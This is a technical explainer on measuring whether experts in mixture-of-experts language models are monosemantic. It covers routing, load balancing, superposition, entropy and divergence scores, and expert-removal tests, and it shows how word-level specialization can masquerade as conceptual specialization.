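# Measuring whether experts in mixture-of-experts models are monosemantic, and how word-level specialization misleads the measures

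## Experts, routers and what monosemanticity can mean

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number called its token ID. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small neural networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model of this kind with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are used for each token.

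Each token passes through only a few experts, so each expert might plausibly have its own subject. Researchers call an expert monosemantic when a single feature or concept explains it, and polysemantic when it serves several unrelated ones. A model made of monosemantic experts would be much easier to inspect, because each expert could be examined separately. Published findings conflict on whether experts are monosemantic. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude that experts in sparsely routed models approach monosemanticity. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, call individual experts polysemantic and find single meanings only in the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers. The findings conflict partly because the papers differ on what to measure, and partly because an expert that specializes in a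 word can look very much like one that specializes in a meaning.

### From hidden state to layer output

At each layer the model represents a token as a vector $h$, its hidden state. The vector starts out as a function of the token ID alone, and the attention layers then mix in information from earlier tokens. In a mixture-of-experts layer a small component called the router multiplies $h$ by a matrix $R$ and so obtains one score per expert, $s = Rh$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

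$$p_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights, runs only those, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} p_e \, E_e(h)$$

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with $k = 2$ the output is $0.64\,E_1(h) + 0.24\,E_2(h)$. OLMoE does the same with 64 experts per layer and $k = 8$. Some other models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one, and some replace the softmax with a normalized sigmoid.

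The router is a linear map, which limits what one can infer from the experts it selects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, and they confirm this on five trained models. But very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores too, so two tokens routed to the same expert need not have much in common.

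Left alone, a router tends to send everything to a handful of experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure, the first layer at first sent every token to one expert, later shared some tokens with a second, and left nearly all the others as dead weight. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

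Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives it. With one expert per token, the loss is 1 when tokens are spread evenly across experts and $N$ when every token goes to the same expert with a router weight of 1. OLMoE's training adds this loss with a coefficient of 0.01.

The penalty's effect on specialization depends on the batch of text over which trainers compute it. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains why. Early models such as OpenMoE balanced each micro-batch, a small slice of the training batch whose tokens often come from one domain. If a slice is all computer code and the loss penalizes uneven use, training pushes code to spread over every expert. Qwen3 balances over the whole global batch, which allows uneven use of experts within a domain, and DeepSeek-V3 adjusts bias terms in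 the router without an auxiliary loss. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that global-batch balancing produces more interpretable specialization but makes training steps take 5.8% longer. A finding about experts in one model may therefore partly reflect how its trainers balanced the load, and may not carry over to a model with a different scheme.

Wang and colleagues argue more formally that if all hidden states share a common direction, a router that nearly minimizes a simplified balancing loss must give that direction the same effect on every expert's score. Shifting all scores equally changes neither the softmax nor the top-$k$ choice, so the shared direction doesn't affect routing. They observe this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. The two models also used different optimizers, so this is only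 suggestive evidence that the balancing loss causes the suppression.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The term "monosemantic" comes from work on single neurons. In that work, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. When several features are present, the activation is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of which properties count as features. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

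The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one example, a model had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored more features when each was rare. This caused some interference, but did little harm because rare features seldom occur together.

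Superposition and polysemanticity are different, as the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the best achievable prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An expert's selection is also an on-or-off event, so sparse routing alone is not guaranteed to produce monosemantic experts, though an expert computes far more than this one neuron does.

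To pull superposed features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary feature, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards close reconstruction and keeps most strengths at zero through a penalty or a hard limit. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons in this way, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that this objective does not directly reward recovering the true structure, so the features may not match the model's own concepts. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, or let a narrow feature absorb part of a broad one,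 so a count of an expert's features may not match the number of concepts it represents.

### Three objects of measurement

People apply "monosemantic" to three parts of the same layer.

Monosemanticity can describe **the routing decision**, meaning which tokens reach an expert. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls routing to an expert monosemantic if a single concept or domain explains it, but hypothesizes that experts instead serve disjoint collections of features. One concept per expert is hard to achieve because text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. The architecture in *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is designed around this difficulty. It assembles 262,144 experts per layer from interchangeable parts, with the stated goal of making them monosemantic.

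**The neurons inside the expert.** In a typical modern expert, two matrices first turn the hidden state into a vector of neuron activations,

$$a = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot W_{\text{up}} h,$$

where Swish is a smooth on-off function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A last matrix then gives the output, $E(h) = W_{\text{down}}\, a$. One can ask of each entry of $a$ whether it tracks a single concept. Routing does not settle the answer, because the neurons have access to more information than the router. Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that the router matrix cancels out exactly; the selected expert processes both.

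An expert affects the model's prediction only through the vector $p_e E_e(h)$, its output scaled by its router weight, which the layer adds to the token's running representation. Herbst and colleagues point out that this vector may be close to zero even when the expert is selected, so selection alone doesn't show that the expert had much effect. They therefore rank an expert's examples by the vector's length, $p_e \lVert E_e(h) \rVert$, instead of by router weight.

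An expert can be clean on one of these and mixed on another. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by the size of their routed contribution on text from domains such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. The experts containing those neurons nevertheless served several domains. Some of the overlap comes from routing, because the ranking includes the router's weight. But when Zhou and colleagues held fixed how many neurons each expert contributed, the same-domain overlap still exceeded chance by 22 to 40 percentage points. This is evidence that neurons within mixed experts are sorted by domain, but domains are much coarser than concepts, so it doesn't show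 that the neurons are monosemantic.

An expert's output can also be more consistent than its input. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, and such a task can arise in a text on any subject. Conversely, an expert that received only the word "bank" would have perfectly consistent input, but it might still promote "loan" in one sentence and "river" in the next.

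"Monosemantic" does not always refer to one of the three. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) call a toy model more monosemantic when it shows less superposition. They note that its neurons may still be polysemantic, because orthogonal features need not line up with neurons.

### A word, a word class and a meaning

Even with the object fixed at routing, "one concept" leaves room for very different experts. Take three:

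- One receives every "bank", whether the sentence concerns a mortgage or a canoe. This is lexical specialization, a preference for particular token IDs whatever they mean in context.
- The next receives nouns. It gets "bank", "lender" and "river", but not the verb in "don't bank on it". This is syntactic specialization, a preference for a grammatical class or role.
- The last receives financial institutions under any name. It gets "lender", and "bank" in the mortgage sentence, but not the bank where the canoe lies. This is conceptual specialization, a preference for a meaning or function that holds across different words and separates different uses of one word.

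Each has a one-line description, and a lenient reader could call all of them monosemantic. They differ in what should stay the same when the wording changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a rule for dictionary features that also suits experts: a grammatical feature should follow its contrast across different words, whereas a lexical feature need not persist when a word is replaced.

A linear router could produce any of the three, because the hidden state carries both the token ID and the context. Wang and colleagues placed "apple" in everyday text and in computer code, and found that gpt-oss-20b routed it to largely the same experts in the first layer and to increasingly different ones in later layers. A token-only router, which uses only the current token ID, would send the same token to the same experts in every context.

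### Measuring spread and dependence

Most scores for specialization derive from a few quantities in information theory. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and $\log_2 n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Normalized entropy, $H(p)/\log_2 n$, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one can compare layers with 8 and with 64 experts.

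The meaning of an entropy measure depends on which distribution it is computed over. Per-token router entropy is the spread of the router's weights for one token, which by itself does not indicate what any expert handles. Label entropy is the spread of domain or concept labels among the tokens one expert receives, and vocabulary entropy is the spread of token IDs among those same tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, usually a baseline:

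$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and swapping them can change its value. Herbst and colleagues use a symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint and never exceeds one bit.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $S$ record whether the expert receives a token, and $Y$ the token's label:

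$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once $S$ is known. Conditional mutual information holds a third variable fixed, here the token ID $T$, and averages over its values:

$$I(S;Y \mid T) = \sum_t p(t)\, I(S;Y \mid T = t)$$

In words: among occurrences of the same word, how much does selection still reveal about meaning?

A made-up text of eight tokens illustrates the scores. "Bank" appears four times, three times meaning the institution and once meaning the riverside. "Lender", "river", "the" and "flooded" appear once each. The label records whether a token refers to a financial institution, and half of them do. All values are in bits.

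| Expert | Vocabulary entropy | Label entropy | Divergence of its labels from the whole text | Mutual information with label | The same, given token ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "bank" | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Nouns | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Financial institutions | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

The word expert and the noun expert both get positive scores for a concept that neither tracks, and which one scores higher depends on the measure. Divergence is higher for the word expert. Mutual information is higher for the noun expert, because it also counts the tokens that the expert does not receive, and none of those refers to a financial institution. Only the measure in the last column is zero for both experts.

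But the scores in the last column change easily with the examples. If we add a verb, as in "don't bank on it", the noun expert also gets a positive score, because grammar now separates some uses of "bank" that differ in meaning. If we instead replace the riverside with a fourth institution, as might happen in a corpus of financial news, the word determines the label. The last column then falls to zero for all three experts, and the word expert's label entropy also falls to zero, the same as that of the expert for financial institutions. Which scores would tell these three experts apart, and on what text?

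## Routing frequencies and entropy over domain and concept labels

One direct way to find out whether an expert has a subject is to run labelled text through the model and count which tokens reach the expert. The usual count comes from the 2024 paper on OLMoE, in which Muennighoff and colleagues define an expert's domain specialization as the share of a domain's tokens for which the expert is among the top $k$:

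$$\text{domain specialization}(e, D) = \frac{N_{e,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, such as scientific papers or computer code, and $N_{e,D}$ is the number of those tokens routed to expert $e$. The baseline for the score is the share of a domain's tokens each expert would receive if routing ignored the domain and used all experts equally. This is 12.5% for OLMoE, which selects 8 of 64 experts, and 25% for Mixtral-8x7B, an earlier open model that selects 2 of 8.

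OLMoE's experts specialized by domain much more than Mixtral's. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. In a middle layer, arXiv papers and code from GitHub often went to the same experts. Tokens from C4, a general crawl of the web, were spread much more evenly across experts. Mixtral's experts each received close to 25% of the tokens in every layer, for both specialized and general text. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's trainers initialized all its experts from one dense model, which would have limited how far the experts could diverge. But Mixtral also has an eighth as many experts per layer, so each has to cover more text, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

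### Experts given a domain, and domains given an expert

Domain specialization describes which experts a domain uses, $P(e \mid D)$. Whether routing to an expert is monosemantic depends on the reverse, $P(D \mid e)$: which domains the expert's tokens come from. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(D \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(e)}$$

where $P(e)$ is the fraction of all tokens that reach the expert. For a rare domain they can be far apart. ArXiv papers supply 21.1 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training mix, about 0.5%. Suppose an expert receives every arXiv token and also 12.5% of everything else. Its domain specialization for arXiv is 100%, yet arXiv makes up only 4% of its input. An expert that received arXiv papers and nothing else would get the same score.

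Entropy can also be computed in either direction, over the experts that receive a category's tokens or over the labels of the tokens that an expert receives (label entropy). *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) takes the first direction and measures how widely the tokens of one language spread over the experts. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) does the same for linguistic categories. Low entropy means that a category uses few experts, but those experts may also serve every other category. The second paper therefore adds a distance between the expert distributions of two categories, the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when both categories use each expert equally often.

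Per-token router entropy is largely independent of either direction. Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to the one with the higher router weight, and the text is half code and half fiction. One router gives a weight of 0.99 to the first expert for tokens with odd IDs and to the second for tokens with even IDs. Its per-token entropy is only 0.08 bits, but if odd and even IDs are equally common in code and in fiction, both experts receive equal amounts of code and fiction. Another router gives the first expert a weight of 0.6 for code and 0.4 for fiction. Its per-token entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, but the first expert receives only code.

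Researchers sometimes confuse the two when describing training objectives. The Monet architecture has a penalty that grows as the router's largest weight for a token falls below one, and Park and colleagues describe it as a measure of specialization. But the penalty encourages confident choices, which need not be choices by subject. The odd–even router would incur a penalty of only 0.01.

### Correcting for the mix of the corpus

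Suppose an expert receives 100 tokens: 80 from code, 10 from biomedical papers and 10 from fiction. Its label entropy is

$$-(0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.92 \text{ bits.}$$

The maximum for three labels is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the normalized label entropy is about 0.58. This could reflect a moderate preference for code, or the expert could be receiving tokens at random from a corpus that is 80% code, 10% biomedical and 10% fiction. The table compares the same 100 tokens with three different corpora. Preference for a label is its share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of the corpus.

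| Corpus (code / biomedical / fiction) | Normalized label entropy | Preference for code | Preference for each of the others | Divergence from corpus (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.58 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.20 |

In the last corpus, most of the expert's input is still code, but the expert receives less than its share of code and four times its share of biomedical text and fiction. Label entropy alone cannot distinguish the three cases.

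By Bayes' rule, the preference $P(D \mid e)/P(D)$ equals $P(e \mid D)/P(e)$, so dividing OLMoE's domain specialization by the expert's overall selection rate also gives the preference. The 12.5% baseline is therefore correct only for an expert that receives 12.5% of all tokens.

Small samples create apparent specialization too, because an expert that receives ten tokens will rarely match the corpus exactly, even if its selection is unrelated to the labels. Herbst and colleagues correct for both problems, although they sort tokens into clusters instead of using labelled sources. Their score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an expert's mix of tokens and the average mix in its layer. They compare it with the score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from that average.

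### Divergence from uniform use

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, chose a different baseline. They recorded routing in five models while the models answered nine sets of test questions, on subjects such as medicine, law, mathematics and software engineering. For each set, they calculated what share of all selections in a layer went to each expert. Their specialization score is the divergence of that distribution from a uniform one, averaged over the $L$ layers:

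$$S_{\text{spec}}(D) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_l(e \mid D)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

A companion score, domain isolation, is one minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's distribution over experts and those of the other domains.

| Model | Experts selected per layer | Divergence, medicine | Divergence, law | Divergence, mixed knowledge | Isolation across the nine sets |
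|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.58 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 8 of 128 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.37–0.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 8 of 160 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.26–0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.22–0.40 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models divide their experts by domain, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 share experts across domains.

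The uniform baseline makes the first score hard to interpret. Imagine a layer with four experts in which one receives 70% of the selections and the others 10% each, whatever the domain. The divergence from uniform is 0.64 bits for every domain, yet no expert prefers any of them. More generally, the average of the divergence over domains splits into two parts:

$$\sum_D P(D)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(e \mid D)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big) = I(E;D) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(e)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

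The DBES score is the sum of two parts. The first is the mutual information between expert and domain, the quantity a measure of domain preference should capture. The second is how unevenly the model uses its experts overall.

Results for the two versions of Qwen3-30B suggest that this matters in practice. The Thinking version, trained to write out its reasoning, has higher divergence on eight of the nine sets, which Wang, Lu and colleagues take as a sign that complex reasoning needs precise routing. But its isolation is lower on seven of the nine. On one set of coding problems, divergence rises from 0.44 to 0.64 while isolation falls from 0.54 to 0.41. One would expect this pattern if the Thinking version relied more heavily on the same experts in every domain, perhaps because reasoning text is similar across subjects. The gap between the Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 is better supported because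 it also appears in the isolation scores, which heavier use of the same experts in every domain would lower.

Wang, Lu and colleagues also checked whether grammatical words were driving the results. When they restricted the analysis of Qwen3-235B to proper nouns and technical terms, the divergence fell only from 2.34 to 2.15. Both values are more than twice the highest score for any single domain in the same model, and the paper does not explain why. The small drop is some evidence against a purely syntactic explanation, but it does not rule out a lexical one. Proper nouns and technical terms are the words that best identify a domain, so experts that merely sorted words could score high on them.

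The paper's strongest claim for the benchmark rests on an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on medical and legal text while steering tokens toward preselected experts. Accuracy rose from 66% to 94.48%, a gain of about 28 points, though the paper reports an absolute gain of 42.8%. The experiment doesn't validate the divergence score, because the researchers selected the experts with two other measures, both of routing stability. It also doesn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of training on medical and legal text.

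Zhou and colleagues use a baseline that accounts for busy experts, though they count neurons instead of tokens. They check whether a domain's share of the specialized neurons in an expert exceeds its share of all specialized neurons in the layer. If specialization followed the busiest experts, the two shares would match. The experts where a domain exceeded its layer-wide share made up only 13–23% of all experts on average but contained 66–83% of the domain's neurons. So domains do concentrate in different experts, even when most of those experts serve several domains.

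The value of $k$ also limits these scores. If every token of a domain went to the same $k$ experts, each would get $1/k$ of the selections, and the entropy over experts would be $\log_2 k$ instead of zero. This minimum is 0.5 for OLMoE and 0.33 for Mixtral on the normalized scale, so the same value can mean complete concentration in one model and considerable spread in the other. The highest possible divergence from uniform is $\log_2(N/k)$ for $N$ experts, which is 4 bits for the Qwen models and 5 for DeepSeek-R1, so a lower maximum does not explain DeepSeek-R1's low scores. Preferences are also limited, because no expert in a perfectly balanced layer can receive more than $N/k$ times its share of a domain, which is 8 times in OLMoE and 4 times in Mixtral.

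### A corpus with known domains

A low score may also reflect how trainers balanced the load across experts. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a corpus of Wikipedia articles to measure this effect. It contains equal amounts of German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, so there is no need to correct for corpus proportions. Their basic model has a single mixture-of-experts layer and selects 4 of 32 experts, so each language could have four experts to itself.

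Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages, so it makes little sense to expect them to go to one language's experts. Falke and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, and it was right 79% of the time. They treated the tokens it classified correctly and most confidently, about half of the total, as language-specific.

They then built a reference router that sends these tokens only to the four experts for their language and leaves the rest to learned routing. The model with this router predicted held-out text better than any model whose routing was entirely learned. Forcing every token to its language's experts gave the worst results. On this corpus, then, dividing experts by language is useful as long as common tokens are exempt.

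The measure of specialization is routing purity, calculated over the language-specific tokens:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the part of $f_i$ that comes from language $d$. Purity is 1 if every expert receives tokens from a single language and 1/8 if every expert receives tokens from all eight equally. A second measure, utilization, reaches 1 only when all experts receive the same number of tokens.

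Falke and colleagues compared 98 training configurations. When they balanced the load within each sequence, which contained only one language, stronger balancing raised utilization and lowered purity almost linearly. Models could have high values of both when the load was balanced over up to 64 sequences at once. With enough sequences, the choice among four balancing methods made little difference. Capping the number of tokens per expert, a common practice in which the layer skips any excess tokens, reduced the highest purity that models reached. In an eight-layer version, purity was low in the first mixture-of-experts layer and highest in the last, so a score from one layer cannot represent the whole model.

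These results support the explanation that early balancing schemes suppressed specialization. It is less clear whether specialization matters as much on ordinary data. Across the 98 configurations, a combined score for purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction loss on the eight-language corpus. When Falke and colleagues trained the same configurations on Dolma3, a general training mix, the testbed score's correlation with the Dolma3 loss was only −0.28. They also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on Dolma3 and found that balancing over more sequences reduced the loss, especially on specialized text such as mathematics. But measuring purity requires known domains, so they inferred the larger models' gain in specialization from the loss.

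Falke and colleagues chose languages with different scripts so that single tokens would reveal the domain. They had to remove attention from their classifier because, with access to neighboring tokens, it labelled nearly everything correctly, including digits and punctuation. With these scripts, a token-only router could achieve high purity just by recognizing alphabets. Purity on this corpus can therefore show that a training method prevents experts from dividing up the languages, but not whether an expert that receives Thai does anything more than collect Thai characters.

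### Broad labels on ordinary text

Ordinary corpora have less distinct boundaries. Lasy and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile, a collection of text from sources such as arXiv, GitHub and the medical database PubMed. They calculated the preference $P(D \mid e)/P(D)$ for every pair of expert and subset in an early, a middle and a late layer. The values clustered tightly around 1, whereas if each subset had its own experts, most would be near zero and a few would be very high. Some experts had strong peaks on GitHub or arXiv, but such pairs were rare. Mixtral's developers had published a similar analysis in 2024, found little variation between subsets, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

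This is good evidence that experts in gpt-oss-20b don't correspond to sources of text. Lasy and colleagues consider it consistent with their hypothesis that each expert serves many unrelated features scattered over all the sources, but other explanations fit equally well. An expert that handled only commas, only negation or only dates would have a preference near 1 for most prose sources, and someone might reasonably call it monosemantic. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant domains could cut across the Pile's subsets, or that syntax could define them.

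An expert can also have low label entropy without being monosemantic. One that received only arXiv papers would have a label entropy of zero, even if it handled citations, Greek letters and the word "theorem" by unrelated mechanisms. Splitting a label can also change the score when the expert stays the same. An expert that receives equal amounts of Python and SQL has a label entropy of 0 bits if both count as code and 1 bit if they count separately. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that domains usually have their own word distributions, so an expert that specializes only in particular words will tend to appear specialized by domain as well.

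### Removing an expert

Removal tests measure what an expert contributes to the model's answers, which depends on its computation as well as its selection. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes such a test for image classifiers, with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection as concept labels. Its layers mix experts by smoothly varying weights instead of selecting a fixed top $k$. The test sets one expert's weights to zero and records the relative loss of accuracy for each class $c$,

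$$d_c = \frac{y_c - \hat{y}_c}{y_c},$$

where $y_c$ and $\hat{y}_c$ are the accuracies before and after. The expert's class-level polysemanticity is the distance between the vector of these losses and an ideal vector $\mathbf{1}$, which has a 1 for the most affected class and 0 for all others:

$$p = \lVert d - \mathbf{1} \rVert_2$$

An expert scores 0 if removing it destroys the model's accuracy on one class and doesn't affect any other class. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, in classifiers built on two pretrained image models. Many experts in the larger layers also processed a single class or a broader category of similar images, whereas one expert in a layer of 32 processed alligators, limousines and a quilt.

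Some of this decline is arithmetic, since 32 experts cannot cover 1,000 classes with one class each. The score also mixes selectivity with importance. Removing an expert that is solely responsible for 30 classes gives $p = \sqrt{29} \approx 5.4$. If removing an expert lowers one class's accuracy by 1% and has no other effect, $p$ is 0.99, almost the same as the 1 for an expert solely responsible for two classes. So the average can fall toward 1 because each expert matters less, and only values well below 1 show that experts are both selective and necessary. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. The paper's plots of the accuracy losses themselves are more convincing, and show the losses concentrating on fewer classes as the number of experts grows. For language models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* gives only examples of the tokens that experts process, because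 no comparable set of fine-grained labels exists.

Park and colleagues used broader labels for Monet. They assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice that for the next-highest subject. On average, 2.2% of the experts qualified for each subject, or about 31% in total, so more than two thirds had no subject. They then deleted the experts for one subject at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

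Deleting a subject's experts reduced accuracy in that subject by between 0.4 and 5.5 percentage points. Chemistry lost 5.5 points and biology 4.7, but law lost only 0.8. Most effects on other subjects were smaller than a point, with exceptions such as the 2.4 points biology lost when the chemistry experts were deleted. Some of these figures are based on few questions. In engineering, each question is worth about 0.7 points, so the loss of 4.1 points amounts to roughly six questions.

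No expert in OLMoE met the rule used for Monet. Park and colleagues instead removed the most activated expert for each subject, and the resulting accuracy losses matched the subjects poorly. Biology accuracy fell by 1.7 points when they removed the top expert for biology and by 6.7 points when they removed the top expert for chemistry. They attribute this to polysemantic experts, but the comparison with Monet is uneven because the most activated expert for a subject may be highly activated in every subject, and the rule for Monet was designed to exclude such experts.

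OLMoE has an expert that receives nearly all of arXiv but none that qualifies for chemistry or law. Part of the difference comes from the labels, because exam questions in 14 subjects resemble one another far more than scientific papers resemble web pages. The rules also differ. An expert that receives 100% of arXiv and 60% of GitHub has a striking domain specialization, but it would fail a rule that requires the top label's share to be twice the runner-up's.

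Park and colleagues found larger effects with programming languages, in a version of Monet trained on code. They measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the experts for a language reduced this by 30.6 points for Python, 26.6 for PHP and 9.1 for JavaScript, while the average change in the other languages never exceeded 1.8 points. Each group of experts clearly matters mainly for its own language, but programming languages have their own keywords and function names. Removing a group in which each expert handled a few Python keywords, regardless of what those keywords did in the program, could produce the same loss.

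## How concentrated an expert's vocabulary is

Because domain scores can't tell an expert for Python from one for a few Python keywords, researchers also count the words themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues do this with vocabulary specialization, which replaces the domain in their earlier formula with a single token ID $x$:

$$\text{vocabulary specialization}(e, x) = \frac{N_{x,e}^{(k)}}{N_x}$$

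Here $N_x$ is the number of times $x$ occurs in the text, and $N_{x,e}^{(k)}$ is the number of those occurrences for which expert $e$ is among the top $k$. The score measures the routing decision, not the expert's computation. Setting $k = 1$ counts only the expert with the highest router weight. If routing were uniform, each of OLMoE's 64 experts would then receive 1.6% of a word's occurrences. With $k = 8$, each would receive 12.5%, and eight experts can each score 100% on the same word.

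The best-known examples come from layer 7 of OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues used $k = 1$ and a random 0.5% of the validation text from the C4 web crawl, and left out token IDs that occurred fewer than ten times.

| Expert | Words it receives (share of each word's occurrences) | Words the model predicts next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), pray (81%), Quran (80%), Lord (76%) | Him (94%), sin (90%), glory (72%) |
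| 37 | Sunday, Christmas, rugby, Championship (all 100%) | days (91%), anniversary (90%), Olympics (78%) |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%), Singapore (88%) | other geographic terms |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%), husband (70%) | hood (36%), mother (35%), married (27%) |

These lists look like topics, and they help explain the domain results. Expert 3, which favors family words, is among the three most active experts in the layer on text from books. Expert 4, which the table omits, favors units and measurements such as "sq" and "GHz", and is one of the experts that often receive both scientific papers and code. Other experts in the layer have no topic. Experts 23 and 48, which the router often selects together, both favor connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Then".

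A percentage below 100 is ambiguous because vocabulary specialization measures how many occurrences went to other experts but not what those occurrences had in common. The 76% for "Lord" might mean that the router separates the deity from British peers. It might equally mean that two experts had similar scores and small differences in the hidden state decided between them.

### Current words and predicted words

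The right-hand column of the table uses a second version of the score, in which $x$ is the next token instead of the current one. The next token can be either the one that actually follows or the one the model predicts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialization is higher in OLMoE's later layers, and that those layers specialize more by predicted token than by input token.

This happens because the hidden state contains different information at each depth. At the first layer, it is computed from the current token ID. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by an output matrix to score every possible next token, so by then it must contain the prediction. Routers in early layers therefore have little information about the next token, but in later layers that information is strong enough for a linear router to use.

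Weak specialization by input token in a late layer is no evidence that an expert follows meaning, because the expert may be sorting by the word the model is about to predict. For example, a late-layer expert might receive "the" mainly where the model is about to predict "bank", as in "she paid the money into the" and "he works at the". Its specialization for the input token "the" would be tiny, because "the" occurs everywhere, while its specialization for the predicted token "bank" could be high. The expert would still be sorting by word, and might also receive "the" in "they moored the canoe to the", where "bank" means something else.

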